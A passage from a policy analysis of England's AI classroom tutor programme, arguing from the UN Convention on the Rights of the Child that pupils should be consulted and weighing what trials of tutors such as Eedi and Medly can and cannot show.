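The department's announcements give pupils no part in the design. Partner schools may well involve them, but nothing requires it. The government asked parents and pupils for their views in research it published in 2024, but that research was about AI in schools generally and came before ministers announced this plan.

The United Kingdom ratified the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1991. Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. Article 12 gives every child who can form a view the right to express it in matters that affect them, and requires adults to give it due weight according to the child's age and maturity. In its 2021 guidance on digital technology (General Comment No. 25), the committee that oversees the convention said governments should involve children in making digital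 policy and ensure that companies engage with children when developing products.

Article 12 gives children a right to be heard, not to decide, and "due weight" lets adults treat different views differently. Pupils' poor judgement of their own learning, which the Turkish trial showed, is therefore not a reason to leave them out. A fourteen-year-old's belief that a chatbot taught her algebra deserves little weight beside an exam result. But only she can report being embarrassed when the whole class can see that the pupils with the AI are those on free school meals, so that account deserves a great deal of weight. The convention's committee has said that adults cannot properly work out a child's best interests without hearing the child.

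Teachers can sometimes speak for pupils very well. When the Eedi tutors cut short the AI's questions, they were acting on behalf of a bored or frustrated child, which the model could not have done. But they were working with an actual pupil, while a teacher in a design meeting has to imagine one. In Singapore, lecturers imagined a struggling student who asked thoughtful follow-up questions, but the real students seldom asked them.

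Teachers also have their own interests. A daily report from the tutor on every pupil's misunderstandings would be useful to a teacher, and *AI Classroom Tutors* lists such feedback as one of the tools' benefits. Pupils might use the tutor more honestly if it didn't report them. Someone has to argue the pupils' side, and the convention allows representatives to speak for children in official proceedings, but a teacher who would benefit from the reports is a poor choice for that role.

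The first Eedi trial shows how little researchers can hear from pupils, even in careful research. The researchers interviewed five supervising tutors in depth but only surveyed the pupils, and 27 of 165 replied. Those who had received tutoring rated its helpfulness at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for those with hints, a small difference among very few people. The ratings don't show what pupils would have changed.

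### What defenders of the programme can answer

Teachers can improve a tutor even if nobody asked them about the policy behind it. A teacher who persuades a Pioneer to make its tutor stop when the pupil has understood has helped every child who uses it. Lumilo's teachers greatly improved its smart glasses, though they had no say over whether to have them. The critics' case is weak on this point, since nothing in Arnstein's ladder implies that tools from the lower rungs teach badly. The danger in England is that the software won't do what teachers ask, as happened with StudyBuddy, which didn't enforce the limits lecturers had asked for. The department plans an online "Reading Room" where, according to Find a Tender, other companies can see the standards and insights the programme produces. If it also published what teachers at each partner school asked for and what the company changed in response,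 outsiders could see how much influence the teachers had.

Defenders can also argue that setting the agenda is a government's job. Ministers answer to an elected parliament, and nobody expects a national debate before the department buys textbooks. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks teachers should have held a veto. It is weaker for pupils, because thirteen-year-olds can't vote, and weaker still because the department responsible has just ceased to exist and it is unclear which minister would answer for the programme. An elected government is entitled to decide, but article 12 still requires it to listen to pupils first.

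The strongest reply is that trials can stop a bad tool regardless of who designed it. Kenney's article quotes an assurance about the programme: "If it does not work, we will not do it." Keeping this promise would protect pupils better than any number of workshops. To keep it, the department has to define "work" in advance by specifying the test, the comparison and the smallest gain that would count. It does not appear to have done so.

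A trial that started in January 2027 would also have only eleven months before the tools are due in schools. An earlier, independently evaluated trial of Eedi's platform, with 3,448 pupils in 20 schools, found no clear effect after six months. The effect was 0.17 SD after a year, 0.46 after eighteen months and about 0.3 after two years. These estimates vary enough that the exact pattern may be partly due to chance. A second trial, in which only a third of the teachers used Eedi in class, found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A one-term trial could easily have led to the rejection of a product that later helped pupils, and a short test close to the practised material could lead to the approval of one with no lasting benefit.

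Better-designed trials are planned, but mostly of other products. The Education Endowment Foundation has announced three for spring and summer 2027. Verian will test the guided mode of Google's Gemini for maths homework with 13- and 14-year-olds in up to 51 schools. The Behavioural Insights Team will compare guided chatbots, ordinary chatbots and no AI for science revision, with an unaided test one or two weeks later. A group led by the University of Leeds will study what pupils retain after about three weeks and how well they judge when to hand a task to AI.

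One Pioneer's tutor has at least been through a quick trial. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), teachers in English secondary schools ran four-week experiments with Medly for pupils revising science topics they had already covered. An online platform, rather than the teacher or the researchers, randomly assigned each pupil to a group, and pupils sat a test before and after. Running these trials gives teachers influence that a design workshop can't, because they can produce a result the company doesn't like.

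Even a perfect trial gives grounds to stop a tool only on the outcomes it measures. Suppose a Pioneer's tutor raises maths scores by 0.1 SD, but pupils on free school meals lose small-group sessions with a teaching assistant because the school thinks the software has replaced them. The tutor would be judged a success unless someone had recorded the lost sessions, which a pupil or parent would have mentioned.

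The department could test part of Williamson's question in a trial that gives some schools the AI tutor and others the same money for human tutoring of fewer pupils. It would have to ask people about the rest. The Pioneers' contracts don't include buying any AI tutors, so ministers still have a separate decision to make before the tools reach schools, and they could ask pupils and parents about it first.
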